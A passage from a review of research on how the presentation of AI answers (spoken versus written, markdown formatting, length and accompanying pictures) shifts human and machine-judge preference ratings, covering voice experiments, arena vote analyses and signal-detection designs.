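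A 13-point shift reverses the result of a close contest but not a lopsided one. The test is good evidence that speech changes how people compare particular answers, and it implies that some winners change too, but it doesn't show how many.

The three largest disagreements suggest how this can happen:

- Someone asked for an interesting fact about fish. One answer gave three facts and the other gave one. Readers preferred three facts by 34 points, and listeners preferred one by 33. A listener complained that the longer answer "went off course".
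- A request for a six-month wrestling storyline produced one richer story that broke off early and crowned its champion after three months. Readers marked it down, but listeners preferred it by 18 points. It is harder to check a plot against a calendar while listening to a narrator for over a minute.
- One film recommendation ended with several lines of invented dialogue. Readers could skip them and rated the two answers almost equally. Listeners had to hear them and put that answer 42 points behind.

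These are the most extreme of 100 cases, so chance probably exaggerated them. More broadly, readers and listeners chose different winners for 68% of the 40 prompts that made sense only in light of the previous turn, compared with 35% of the self-contained prompts. Two panels voting at random would differ on about half, so noise is unlikely to explain the 68%. But this was one of several patterns the researchers looked for, and the type of request (factual, creative and so on) did not significantly predict the effect of speech.

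Raters' written reasons also differed. Listeners used the words "user" and "help" more often, and readers used "detail" more often. Broukhim and colleagues suggest that listening encourages people to ask whether an answer serves the person who asked, while reading encourages them to inspect its content. Word counts are weak evidence for this, but the examples are consistent with it.

### Changing the voice

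The single neutral voice in the main experiment might have narrowed the rating gap by making all the answers sound alike. To check, Broukhim and colleagues played 30 of the prompts to new listeners in three other voices, with 15 to 17 raters per voice. This test is closer to a true channel ablation than the main experiment, since everyone listens and only the voice changes.

| Form | Words per minute | Pitch variation relative to original voice | Mean rating gap | Length effect |
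|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | n/a | n/a | 41.4 | 5.32 |
| Kokoro, original female voice | 158 | 1.00 | 29.3 | 4.73 |
| Kokoro, male voice | 144 | 1.47 | 28.1 | 1.83 |
| Qwen3-TTS, female voice | 131 | 1.08 | 26.1 | 2.99 |
| Chatterbox, default voice | 200 | 1.90 | 36.7 | 6.68 |

The male Kokoro voice and the Qwen voice produced gaps about as narrow as the original voice did, so the main finding doesn't depend on one voice or one synthesiser. Chatterbox, the most expressive voice, closed about 61% of the distance between speech and text in the model's estimates. But the sample was small, and after correction for multiple comparisons, Chatterbox's gap did not differ significantly from the gap for either text or the original voice.

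Expressiveness is one possible cause of the wider gap, but Chatterbox also had a different engine and speaker from the original voice, and it spoke about 27% faster. Across the four voices, the rating gap rises in the same order as speaking rate. It follows pitch variation less closely, because the male Kokoro voice varied its pitch nearly 50% more than the original and produced a slightly smaller gap. Four voices are too few to show that speed is responsible, but they give no reason to favor expressiveness over speed. Sound quality is a less likely cause, because listeners rated Chatterbox's about the same as the original's.

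The length effect also varied significantly between voices. It was larger with Chatterbox than in text, which is evidence against a general rule that speech makes people like long answers less. Perhaps listeners mind extra words less when the voice is fast, though nobody has tested this directly.

Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, show why testing one voice per synthesiser is not enough. They had six commercial synthesisers, with eight voices each, speak 120 short replies from role-played customer-service calls. On each trial, listeners heard two synthesisers speak the same words. The spread among voices within a synthesiser was about three quarters as large as the spread between synthesisers, so researchers who tested only one voice from each could easily mistake a popular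 voice for a better synthesiser.

Half of the 455 listeners chose the voice that sounded more like a real person, and the other half chose the one they would rather talk to. Both groups tended to favour faster speech and fewer pauses between clauses. Varied pitch raised the odds of being chosen as someone to talk to, but had no clear association with sounding human. These are correlations across existing voices, so they can't prove that speed or pitch caused the choices, but they make both plausible reasons for Chatterbox's result. A factorial experiment could separate the effects of speed and pitch by giving one synthetic speaker two speeds and two ranges of pitch.

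### Hearing the conversation as well

In the main experiment, listeners read the conversation and then heard the answers, which is an odd mixture. In a second follow-up, new listeners heard the conversation too. One group heard a single voice for both the user's and the assistant's turns, while the other heard a male voice for the user and a female voice for the assistant. Both groups heard the answers in their original voice. The researchers used a different set of 30 prompts, about half of which had also appeared in the voice follow-up, and recalculated the original groups' figures using only those prompts.

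| Form | Raters | Mean rating gap | Length effect | Raters who barely varied their ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in text | 46 | 31.9 | 4.56 | 6 |
| Written conversation, spoken answers | 46 | 19.0 | 3.16 | 7 |
| Everything spoken, one voice | 22 | 16.5 | 0.64 | 10 |
| Everything spoken, two voices | 23 | 29.1 | 1.29 | 2 |

Giving the speakers different voices nearly restored the gap found in text. In the model's estimates, it closed about 68% of the distance between text and the original form of speech. Using a single voice for both speakers left the gap as narrow as before. Listeners may compare answers more decisively when they can easily follow who said what. The length effect was close to zero in both groups that heard the conversation.

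The one-voice group's results need caution because the reliability for a single rater was only .032. Ten of the group's 22 members gave nearly every answer a similar rating. Inattentive raters who leave the slider in one place also produce small gaps, which would look like a narrower threshold. When the researchers excluded the faster half of the group, the remaining raters had a mean gap of 19.6, close to the original listeners' 19.0. The narrow gap therefore doesn't depend on the inattentive raters. Nobody knows whether the single voice bored these raters or the researchers recruited an unlucky sample.

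The correction also reduces the apparent effect of the second voice. With all raters included, the two-voice group's gap was 12.6 points wider than the one-voice group's. With only the slower raters, it was 9.5 points wider. That is about the same as the difference between the two-voice group and the original listeners, which narrowly missed significance (p = .053).

The wider gaps reflected stronger preferences, but not more agreement among raters. The average over all raters had a reliability of .454 in the two-voice group and .657 among the original listeners.

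### Machine judges that listen

If a machine judge rates speech as people do, developers can save a lot of listening time. Broukhim and colleagues asked models from three families to rate the 200 answers in both forms. The models processed the sound directly rather than a transcript. In the table, average error is how far a model's rating typically falls from the mean human rating, in points.

| Machine judge | Correlation, text | Correlation, speech | Average error, text | Average error, speech |
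|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .693 | .698 | 14.3 | 12.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | .475 | .707 | 20.1 | 13.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 Omni Flash | .625 | .723 | 18.5 | 12.3 |

All three came closer to human ratings in speech than in text. The pattern held when the researchers removed differences in overall rating level, so it isn't fully explained by machine judges and listeners both giving high ratings. Listeners rated answers about 6 points higher than readers did. For GPT-4o, the correlation with human ratings barely changed between text and speech, so the advantage of speech is much clearer in the other two families.

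An error of 12 points is still large when listeners often choose a winner on a gap of 20. A judge can also raise its correlation by recognising that some prompts got better answers than others, which doesn't help it choose within a pair. The results support using machine ratings to decide where to direct human effort, a more modest use than the one Broukhim and colleagues propose when they call these ratings viable stand-ins for human ones. Where a machine judge's ratings of two answers differed most, a single human rating matched the full panel's winner 76% of the time in speech and 78% in text. Where its ratings were almost the same, the figures were 52% and 49%. The panel included the single rater, so these percentages somewhat overstate how well one rater predicts the others.

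A machine judge can also respond to features of the sound that have little to do with the answer. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) made controlled changes to recordings and gave them to four models trained to assess speech and two general-purpose Gemini models. Five of the six could compare two clips directly. Fifteen human listeners also judged 60 of the pairs. The table shows how often each favoured the changed version, with ties counted as half.

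| Change to the recording | Machine judges | Human listeners |
|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder | 57.8% | 61.2% |
| Richer wording with the same meaning | 70.7% | 54.7% |
| Happy delivery instead of neutral | 53.1% | 40.7% |
| Sad delivery instead of neutral | 40.3% | 21.7% |

People, like the machine judges, favoured the louder clip, so experimenters have to equalise volume before comparing voices. Both groups marked down sad delivery, people more heavily, but only the machine judges clearly preferred richer wording. Recording length alone did not explain this preference, because the plainer version still did not win when it was padded with silence or repeated. A developer who used such a judge to train a voice assistant could end up with wordier speech that human listeners hardly prefer. But the human sample was small, with only 12 to 18 pairs for each kind of change.

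### Voice platforms

Public voting platforms now collect preferences about voice assistants on a much larger scale, but a "voice" assistant may take spoken questions, give spoken answers or both. *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models* (Li, Held and colleagues, 2025) describes Talk Arena, a platform where 484 participants spoke their questions, read the replies and cast 7,500 votes. They preferred a pipeline that transcribed the question and passed it to Llama 3, a text model, over five models that took in sound directly. The level of detail was the most common reason for a vote, given in 31 of 100 explanations. Because participants read the replies, their preferences may not apply to an assistant that speaks its answers.

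On Voice Showdown, run by the data company Scale, people speak and then vote between two answers, which they read in one mode and hear in the other. In *Voice Showdown*, Gosai, Gu and colleagues (2026) added answer length, formatting and position to a Bradley-Terry model of the logged votes. The coefficient for rich formatting was 0.31 when people read the answers and 0.07 when they heard them. Longer answers had an advantage in both modes.

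The drop from 0.31 to 0.07 is what one would expect if speech hides the layout, but the comparison isn't an ablation, because the two modes involve different sets of models and different answers, and the listening mode still displays a transcript. A cleaner test would generate one pair of answers and randomly assign the user to see the transcript, hear the voice or get both.

Voice Showdown also found a slight advantage for the first spoken answer, whereas Broukhim and colleagues' listeners favoured the second. This may be because Broukhim and colleagues' listeners had to play both clips to the end, while Voice Showdown users can vote after three seconds of each, so some may have heard much more of the first.

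The platform pairs voices of the same gender and switches the user's current assistant to an unfamiliar voice so that the user can't recognise it. The choice of voice still affects the results. In a shorter announcement with the same title, Gu, Gosai and Siegel (2026) report that one model's best voice had a win rate 30 percentage points higher than its worst.

Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Overview* describes an arena in which people hold a live call with each of two hidden models, for example to book a dental appointment. Callers can react to delays and misunderstandings as well as to the voice and the words. In August, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), callers' favourite model succeeded at 74.6% of its tasks, while another succeeded at 94.7%. Readers can't tell from the votes whether the favourite won on its voice, its speed or its manner, because each call is a new conversation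 and all three change at once.

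## Formatting, length and page layout

People who hear an answer instead of reading it lose its headings, lists and bold type, but they also lose the chance to skim. Researchers who want to measure the effect of layout alone have to keep the answer on the screen and change only how it looks. Most chatbots write in markdown, plain symbols that a chat program turns into headings, bold type, lists and tables, and a few lines of code can delete those symbols. But a change of format often adds new content too, and some of the largest reported effects come from studies where that happened.

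### From plain text to a custom web page

*Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of responding to the same prompt: a plain-text answer, a markdown answer, the top Google search result, a web page that Google's Gemini model wrote for the prompt, and a website that a freelance developer built for it. The researchers drew 100 random prompts from LMArena (a later name for Chatbot Arena) and dropped eight that seemed nonsensical or sensitive. Two raters judged each pair of responses and chose the left one, the right one or neither. The researchers then repeated the test with 100 prompts of their own choosing, mostly requests for information. The table shows how often the first format in each pair won, then how often it lost. Raters were neutral in the rest.

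| Comparison | LMArena prompts | Information prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Markdown against plain text | 81.1% to 1.1% | 84.0% to 13.5% |
| Generated page against markdown | 82.8% to 13.9% | 90.5% to 6.5% |
| Generated page against plain text | 97.0% to 3.0% | 95.5% to 3.5% |
| Search result against markdown | 52.2% to 44.4% | 60.0% to 36.0% |
| Expert's website against generated page | 50.0% to 35.3% | 55.5% to 30.0% |

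Markdown beat plain text by a very large margin, though the formatting may have added no information. Whether it did depends on how the plain text was produced. Leviathan and colleagues describe it only as model output without markdown. It could be the markdown answer with its symbols deleted, or a new answer written under an instruction to avoid formatting, and neither the paper nor its appendix specifies which. Only deleting the symbols would be a channel ablation. In Google's announcement of the system, also titled *Generative UI*, Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2025) call this format "raw text", so raters may instead have seen the unrendered markdown symbols. People might reject such an answer only because the asterisks and hash signs make it look broken.

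The generated page beat markdown by a similar margin, but here the answers certainly differed. In an early version of the system, the researchers gave Gemini about 3,000 words of instructions. They told it to build an interactive application even for a question as simple as the time, avoid long stretches of text, check facts with web searches, and add pictures and, where suitable, sound. Asked to explain fractals, the system produced a page with a historical timeline, sliders for building geometric patterns and a calculator for fractal dimension. A rater who preferred this page could have liked the layout, the pictures, the sliders, the extra material or the facts found by searching, and the vote can't be used to work out how much each contributed. Some of the information prompts, such as "maze generator and solver" and "coloring app for 6 year olds", are also requests for things that a written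 answer can't provide.

How much raters value a web page depends heavily on what it contains. When the researchers removed the guiding principles and matching examples from Gemini's instructions, the resulting pages scored 102 Elo points lower, which implies that the full version would win about 64% of the time. Changing the model had a much larger effect. Pages by Gemini 3 scored 374 points above those by the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose pages contained errors 29% of the time. In the main test, the gap between the generated page and markdown was smaller, at 299 points, though the two gaps are only roughly comparable because the scores come from separate sets of comparisons.

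Across all the comparisons on LMArena prompts, markdown scored 85 points more than the top search result, which implies a win rate of about 62%. Yet when raters compared the two directly, the search result won slightly more often. Giving each format a single score assumes that raters weigh the same things in every comparison. Much of markdown's high score probably comes from easy wins over plain text, where formatting may have been the only visible difference, whereas content also mattered in comparisons with a real website.

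The comparison also left out waiting time. Raters saw finished pages, although the system often took a minute or two to produce one.

### Better pages or just pages?

In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison at Stanford with an experimental system that turned queries into interactive pages. Claude 3.7 wrote the 100 queries, and three people judged each pair of responses by majority vote. Claude 3.7 also built the pages, which beat its own chat answers by 84% to 12% and GPT-4o's by 69% to 30%.

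For the first of these chat answers, Claude had attached a separate document or program in 26% of cases. The researchers deleted these attachments to leave only text. If the text referred to a deleted attachment, raters would have seen an incomplete answer, as with the missing photo in the bowline example.

The system that built the pages also took more steps than the chatbot. It looked up examples on the web, wrote a plan, generated several candidates and revised the best one up to five times. The researchers compared the finished page with one from a simplified version of the system, which skipped the structured plan and the revisions. The full version won by 82% to 13%, almost the same margin as the page's win over the chat answer. Both options were web pages, so the choice of format can't explain this result. Careful preparation may account for much of the preference that people attribute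 to format.

In another test, 76 people supplied 380 of their own queries and judged the results. The page won 50.8% of these comparisons and lost 41.1%, compared with 84% and 12% in the earlier test. Part of the drop comes from the earlier test's use of the majority vote of three raters, which exaggerates a preference. Leaving out ties, the earlier result could reflect as little as a 78% preference among individual raters. The equivalent figure for people's own queries was 55%, so most of the drop remains. Half of the Claude-written queries asked for something interactive, such as a chart of sales data, while people's own queries ranged from travel plans to emotional problems. People also know what they wanted from their own queries.

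The average does not show that participants' preferences were split. About 30% chose the page at least four times out of five, and 18% chose the chat answer at least that often.

### The same content as markdown and as prose

A much smaller experiment came closer to isolating the formatting channel. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer 50 questions in two versions with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose. Soumik and a volunteer then judged 30 of the pairs, choosing the version they would rather read and use. They saw the markdown properly displayed, and the order was randomised separately for each person.

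One evaluator chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, for an average of 57%. They agreed on 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce. Soumik gives a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the result is compatible with no preference or a fairly strong one. Even this margin is too narrow, because it treats 60 verdicts from two people as independent. One of the two had also designed the study and knew what it was testing.

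A third volunteer picked the first answer all 30 times, with the same confidence rating each time. Because the order was random, these choices were split between markdown (14) and prose (16), and Soumik excluded them. If markdown had always come first, this person would have appeared to prefer markdown every time.

Soumik also had five models available by mid-2025 judge the same pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83% and Llama 3.3 73%. These rates exceed the human average by 17 to 40 points. GPT-4o chose markdown 53% of the time, slightly less often than the people did. Soumik concludes that four of the five are biased towards markdown.

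The gap is good evidence that these judges would be poor substitutes for the two people, but weaker evidence of how much weight the judges give to formatting. The answers had identical content, so little besides formatting distinguished them. A judge that applies a slight preference consistently will choose markdown in nearly every pair, while a person with an equally slight preference, whose attention and mood vary, will choose it only a little more than half the time. A researcher could measure the strength of the preference by testing formatting against something else, for example by adding a factual error to the markdown version and making it more serious until the judge switches to prose.

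Soumik's two readers were far less keen on markdown than Google's raters. Counting neutral votes as half, markdown won 90% of Google's comparisons with plain text on the LMArena prompts, well outside Soumik's margin of error. Apart from the small number of people, there are several plausible reasons for this:

- Soumik's plain version was written as prose, with sentences that connect its points. Deleting the symbols from a markdown answer leaves headings stranded among the sentences and lists without their markers, which nobody would write on purpose.
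- The answers may have been shorter. In another part of Soumik's dataset, the basic answers averaged 64 words. If these were similar, they had little to organise, while a long answer to an LMArena prompt can be hard to navigate without headings.
- The prompts differed. A fifth of Soumik's questions asked for creative writing, where headings and bullet points have little use.
- Google's study also included web pages with pictures and animation. If the same raters judged all the formats, they may have come to see their task as judging design.

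Researchers could test the first two explanations by showing raters the same answer formatted, stripped of its formatting symbols, and rewritten as prose, for both short and long answers. If raters disliked only the stripped version, most of Google's result would come from clumsy text rather than a preference for formatting.

### What logged votes show about bold type

Public arenas have far more votes than any of these experiments, but nobody has deliberately varied the formatting of their answers. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government that works much like Chatbot Arena. Their main formatting analysis covers 137,113 decisive votes on French-language answers from 116 models. For each vote, they reconstructed the text on the screen at the time and counted its bold phrases, headings, list items, emoji and code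 blocks.

They then added these counts to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + …)))

Here sA and sB are the scores of the two models, as before. Each *d* is the difference between the two answers on one feature, such as how many more bold phrases A has, measured in standard deviations. Each γ (gamma) is the association between that feature and winning. For bold, γ was about 0.17, so an extra standard deviation of bold went with 19.0% higher odds of winning. In an otherwise even contest, this corresponds to a chance of winning of about 54% instead of 50%.

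The estimate depends heavily on what else is in the model:

| Feature | Fitted alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |

The last column uses slightly fewer votes, but that makes little difference to the estimate for bold. The figures shrink because heavily formatted answers tend to be long and to have several of these features at once, so the estimate for a feature fitted alone also includes the effects of length and the other features. Zilinskas and colleagues also tested whether features interact, for instance whether bold matters more in an answer that already has headings. None of the ten possible pairs showed a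 clear interaction, although the test had limited power because the features are so closely correlated.

Adjusting for formatting left the overall ranking much the same, with a correlation of 0.985 between the models' scores before and after. But many models have similar scores, so a small change in score can move a model many places. Mistral Large fell from 3rd place to 24th, and GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. After the researchers also adjusted for length and language, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places.

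Arenas call this kind of adjustment style control. LMArena introduced it in 2024, with terms for length and markdown. Zilinskas and colleagues recount that it changed LMArena's ranking too, but did not settle whether style was a bias or a sign of a good answer. Compar:IA now applies style control by default. On its live leaderboard in July, turning style control on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

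### What regression cannot rule out

Suppose someone asks how to reset a router. One model gives the six correct steps in order, with the name of each button in bold. The other gets the procedure wrong and writes a vague paragraph. The first answer wins because it is right, but the log records only that the answer with more bold type won. The term for each model's score accounts for one model being better on average, but not for the possibility that a model uses more formatting when its answer contains more information.

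Zilinskas and colleagues found that removing the influence of formatting from an arena's ranking made it agree slightly less well with all seven measures of ability they checked. None of these measures, which included a broad index of model capabilities, depends on votes. If formatting were simply a distraction, the adjustment should have improved agreement. The differences were small enough to be due to chance, so the adjustment may do no harm, but there is no sign that it brings the ranking closer to ability. The models that moved most on the live leaderboard were mostly missing from these comparisons.

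Some of the patterns are easier to explain if formatting is useful to readers. Bold type was clearly associated with winning when people asked for advice (+38.9%) or a summary (+34.7%), both of which contain main points to highlight. For translations, which usually have nothing to emphasise, the estimate was −11.8%, though it could easily be zero. The researchers sorted prompts into these categories by keywords and haven't checked how well this works, so the comparison is only suggestive.

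The association was also weaker in longer conversations. In the formatting-only model, bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange, and 7.4% higher odds when they voted after two or more. Perhaps voters rely less on appearance once they have seen how a model handles follow-up questions. But people choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may have different questions or may have found the first answers hard to tell apart.

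Zilinskas and colleagues recommend randomly varying the formatting of otherwise identical answers. An arena could do this easily by showing each answer without markup to half its visitors. This would combine the scale of logged votes with the experimental control of an ablation.

### Longer or more informative?

An answer's length is harder to isolate than its formatting, because extra words usually carry extra information. In the Compar:IA votes, answers one standard deviation longer had 8.3% higher odds of winning after adjusting for formatting and language. The association was much stronger among shorter answers (+44.6%) than among longer ones (+6.3%). The difference is consistent with people wanting a complete answer and no longer caring about length once they have it. This explanation also fits the mixed results for speech, where people complained about long answers in one experiment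 and rated them higher in another.

An experimenter can separate the effect of length from the effect of information by writing two versions of a text that are equally long but differ in how much information they contain. Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) did this with descriptions of photographs in *When More Words Say Less*. They started with short descriptions written by people, such as one of three girls playing a video game, and had a language model make two longer versions. The padded version used more words to state the same facts, with phrases such as "a total of three girls" and "engaged in the activity". The informative version combined details from five people's descriptions of the same photo, adding that the girls were young, sat side by side and were using a Nintendo Wii with wheels.

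Thirty people each saw 30 photos, each with two descriptions, and chose the description they would rather receive if they couldn't see the picture. When the padded and informative versions were about the same length, people clearly preferred the informative one. They also preferred it to the short original after the researchers adjusted for length.

The instructions helped to produce this result by warning participants that a long description can contain less information than a short one and asking them to take this into account. Kapur and colleagues added the warning because raters often use length as a shortcut for quality. The experiment therefore shows that people value information over padding when told to watch for the difference. It doesn't show whether raters notice padding without a warning, which is what matters for preference data. A second group could test this by judging the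 same pairs without the warning. The padded descriptions were also stilted, so people may have disliked the style as well as the lack of content, although measures of readability and word frequency didn't predict their choices.

The experiment also defines information precisely. A description is more specific, and so more informative, if it fits fewer possible pictures. Kapur and colleagues used an image-matching model to score how well each description fitted its own photo and 4,999 others, then ranked the photos by score, so that a perfect description would rank its own photo first. On average, the right photo ranked 12th for the informative descriptions, 27th for the short originals and 34th for the padded versions.

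Longer descriptions were more specific when people wrote them, but not when the language model did. This may explain why raters use length as a shortcut, since it is a fair guide to how much a human writer has put in. When the researchers asked the model to be as concise as possible, its descriptions became shorter and slightly more specific, but when they imposed a limit of 200 characters, the descriptions lost detail. An experiment that shortens answers will therefore get different results depending on how it shortens them.

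Soumik used two edits to test whether machine judges can tell length from content. In 50 pairs, a model expanded a short answer from an average of 64 words to 178 with elaboration meant to add no facts. In 25 other pairs, a program cut a full answer to about 40% of its length, removing real content. An ideal judge would call the first kind of pair a tie and prefer the full answer in the second.

| Machine judge | Preference for the longer answer, expanded pairs | Chose the full answer, cut pairs |
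|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | +44 points | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 points | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +24 points | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −4 points | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 points | 100% |

The middle column gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the percentage in which it chose the shorter one. All five judges recognised a complete answer, but three of them also favoured longer answers when the extra text was supposed to add nothing. The test is flawed because 16 of the 50 "expanded" answers came out shorter than the originals. Soumik scored these pairs by actual length, so the middle column measures a preference for longer answers rather than strictly for padding. People didn't judge these pairs, so it is unknown whether they would share the preference. In the speech experiment by Huo and colleagues, machine judges favoured richer wording far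 more than human listeners did.

### Bias or help?

Readers have good reasons to prefer formatted answers, although this preference is often called a bias. Headings help them find what they need, and numbered steps help them keep their place while following instructions. Zilinskas and colleagues point to research on signalling, the use of headings, emphasis and pointers to guide attention in teaching materials. A 2018 review by Schneider and colleagues combined 103 studies with 12,201 participants. On average, people who studied material with such signals remembered more, applied it better to new problems, and reported less mental effort. These findings show that a preference for formatting can be sensible even when the words are the same. But the studies tested learning, not the choice between two answers, so they can't show that raters prefer formatted answers for these benefits.

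Formatting may also make a response seem more trustworthy than its content justifies. In the Stanford study, some raters explained their choices by how credible or professional each option seemed, and 86.5% of these comments favoured the generated page. Many of the raters acknowledged that both options answered the question reasonably well. In such cases, a rater who praises one option for "more sound advice" may be responding more to its design than to its advice.

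Both effects can occur at once, and votes on equally accurate answers can't separate them. An experimenter could separate them by writing a correct answer and a subtly wrong one for each question, each in a formatted and an unformatted version. The table gives invented results for two possible kinds of reader.

| What raters see | Correct answer wins if formatting only attracts | Correct answer wins if formatting only helps comparison |
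|---|---|---|
| Both plain | 70% | 70% |
| Both formatted | 70% | 80% |
| Only the correct answer formatted | 80% | 75% |
| Only the wrong answer formatted | 57% | 75% |

If formatting only attracts votes, its effect cancels out when both answers are formatted, and it lowers accuracy when only the wrong answer is. If it helps readers compare the answers, the correct one wins more often when both are formatted, because the error is easier to spot. Formatting probably has both effects on real readers. An arena would have good reason to strip formatting before people vote if it found that formatting mostly attracts votes. If formatting mostly helps readers compare answers, stripping it would make the votes less accurate.

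## Pictures beside the text or in its place

Headings and bold type change how an answer looks, but a picture can also contain information that the words leave out. The web pages that beat markdown in Google's study included pictures, but they differed from the markdown in too many other ways to isolate the pictures' effect.

### Three effects of a picture

Suppose someone asks how to put a slipped chain back on a bicycle. A picture can affect a rater's judgment of the answer in three ways:

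- It can supply evidence about the text. If the instructions take the chain the wrong way round one of the small wheels at the back, an accurate diagram lets the rater spot the mistake. A screenshot of a running program can do the same for code.
- It can have value of its own. The chain follows an S-shaped path that is hard to describe, so the rater may want the diagram however good the instructions are.
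- It can make the text seem better without informing anyone. A photograph of a clean bicycle shows nothing about the chain's path, but the instructions may seem more competent beside it.

Any of these can lead an evaluator to prefer the illustrated answer, and comparing views with and without the picture can't show which is responsible. Researchers also need a view with an uninformative picture, and both a correct and a faulty version of the text. The results in the table are invented.

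| What raters see | Accept the correct text | Accept the faulty text | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 60% | 50% | 0.25 | −0.13 |
| Text and photograph of a bicycle | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Text and accurate diagram | 75% | 35% | 1.06 | −0.14 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell true from false from a general readiness to say "true":

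d′ = z(correct text accepted) − z(faulty text accepted)

c = −½ × [z(correct text accepted) + z(faulty text accepted)]

Here *z* converts a percentage to a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 75% becomes 0.67. The diagram raises d′ because raters can use it to check the text. The photograph leaves d′ almost unchanged but lowers c, so raters accept more text, both correct and incorrect.

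To measure how much raters value the diagram itself, researchers can ask them which text is more accurate and, separately, which answer they would rather receive. If the diagram changes only the second judgment, raters want it for reasons other than its effect on how accurate the text seems. Replacing it with a written description would then test whether they want the picture or just the information in it.

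### Photographs that make claims seem true

Psychologists have tested the effect of uninformative pictures by showing people the same claims with and without them. In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) showed students the names of celebrities, half of which came with a photograph of the person at work. Some students judged the claim "This famous person is alive" for every name, and others judged "This famous person is dead". They had to answer within about three seconds.

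The photographs made people more likely to accept a claim whether it said that someone was alive or that he was dead. A photograph of a politician at a podium, for example, could at most suggest that he is alive. The effect was clear for unfamiliar names and too small to detect for familiar ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Claims | Added information | Effect on c (partial η²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
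| 1A | 92 | Celebrity is alive or dead | Photograph | .05 |
| 1B | 48 | Celebrity is alive or dead, new names | Photograph | .19 |
| 2 | 54 | Unfamiliar celebrity is alive or dead | Photograph or written description | .17 |
| 3 | 70 | Trivia | Photograph | .09 |

Partial η² (eta squared) is the share of the variation in c that the added information accounts for, excluding variation from other factors. In the trivia experiment, a picture of macadamia nuts accompanied the claim that macadamias belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches. Again, the photographs had a clear effect only when the claims were difficult.

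The second experiment replaced some photographs with a few words describing what they showed, such as the person's hair, occupation and podium. These descriptions increased belief about as much as the photographs did. With only 27 people per format, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the two, but since descriptions also increased belief, trust in photography can't be the whole explanation. According to Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021), the best-supported explanation is that a photograph makes it easier to think about the subject of the claim, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. If so, replacing a picture with a description won't remove the effect, and researchers also need a view with neither picture nor description.

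Newman, Garry and colleagues (2015) replicated the effect several times in *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts*, but found that it depends on the context in which people judge. *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013) found that it lasts beyond the moment of judgment. But not every picture persuades. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes a well-known study in which brain images seemed to make neuroscience articles more convincing, and a large replication that found little or no effect.

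Nobody in these experiments judged AI answers. People who rate AI answers usually take much longer than three seconds and read more than one sentence, which may weaken the effect. But they also often judge subjects they know little about, and photographs had the most influence on judgments of unfamiliar names and difficult claims.

### Pictures that carry information

Other pictures are essential to an answer. *NoteVQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions from online communities, used a channel ablation to measure how much information pictures add. The researchers wrote questions about 205 reference texts with pictures. Some questions required a picture, and others needed only the accompanying paragraph. A language model then answered them with the pictures displayed, removed, or replaced by numbered placeholders.

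On the 367 questions that required a picture, accuracy was 97.0% with the pictures, 20.7% without them and 31.3% with placeholders. The accuracy with pictures was bound to be high, because the researchers had already discarded questions that the model couldn't answer with them. More surprisingly, placeholders raised accuracy by 10.6 points without showing anything, so researchers can't assume that they are neutral. Perhaps the model guessed more often when a placeholder marked where a picture belonged. The experiment measured whether a machine could find information, not whether people preferred the illustrated text.

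*Muse* (2024), a collection of conversations in which an assistant recommends products, comes closer to measuring preference. The researchers replaced the pictures in 200 of the conversations with descriptions written by GPT-4o and kept the text. People who compared the two versions preferred the one with pictures 97% of the time.

This is strong evidence that pictures matter when people shop, but it doesn't isolate the value of seeing a product instead of reading about it. The descriptions made the conversations longer and sometimes got a product's style wrong. When the conversation was only about product attributes, people no longer clearly favored the pictures. The comparison also lacked a version without pictures or descriptions, so some of the 97% may reflect dislike of long descriptions.

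People also seem to trust illustrated answers more, though the evidence comes from comparing two whole systems. In *Towards a Multimodal Document-grounded Conversational AI System for Education* (2025), 30 people used two AI tutors, one text-only and one that added images from a textbook. Twenty preferred the illustrated tutor for trustworthiness and reliability, and three preferred the other. But participants also described its answers as more detailed, praised the bold type, and used the images to find the relevant part of the textbook. A source that people can open gives them a good reason for trust that a decorative image doesn't. Some participants found several images overwhelming, and one complained that the tutor "just gave too much information".

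### News captions judged beside the photograph

Raters may rely less on writing style when they can check the words against a picture. Earlier studies of text alone found that people try to recognize AI writing by unreliable signs, such as an impersonal tone or long and rare words. Jiang (2026), in *Symbolic Language, Embodied Worlds*, argues that a picture reduces this bias for news captions because people can judge whether the caption fits it.

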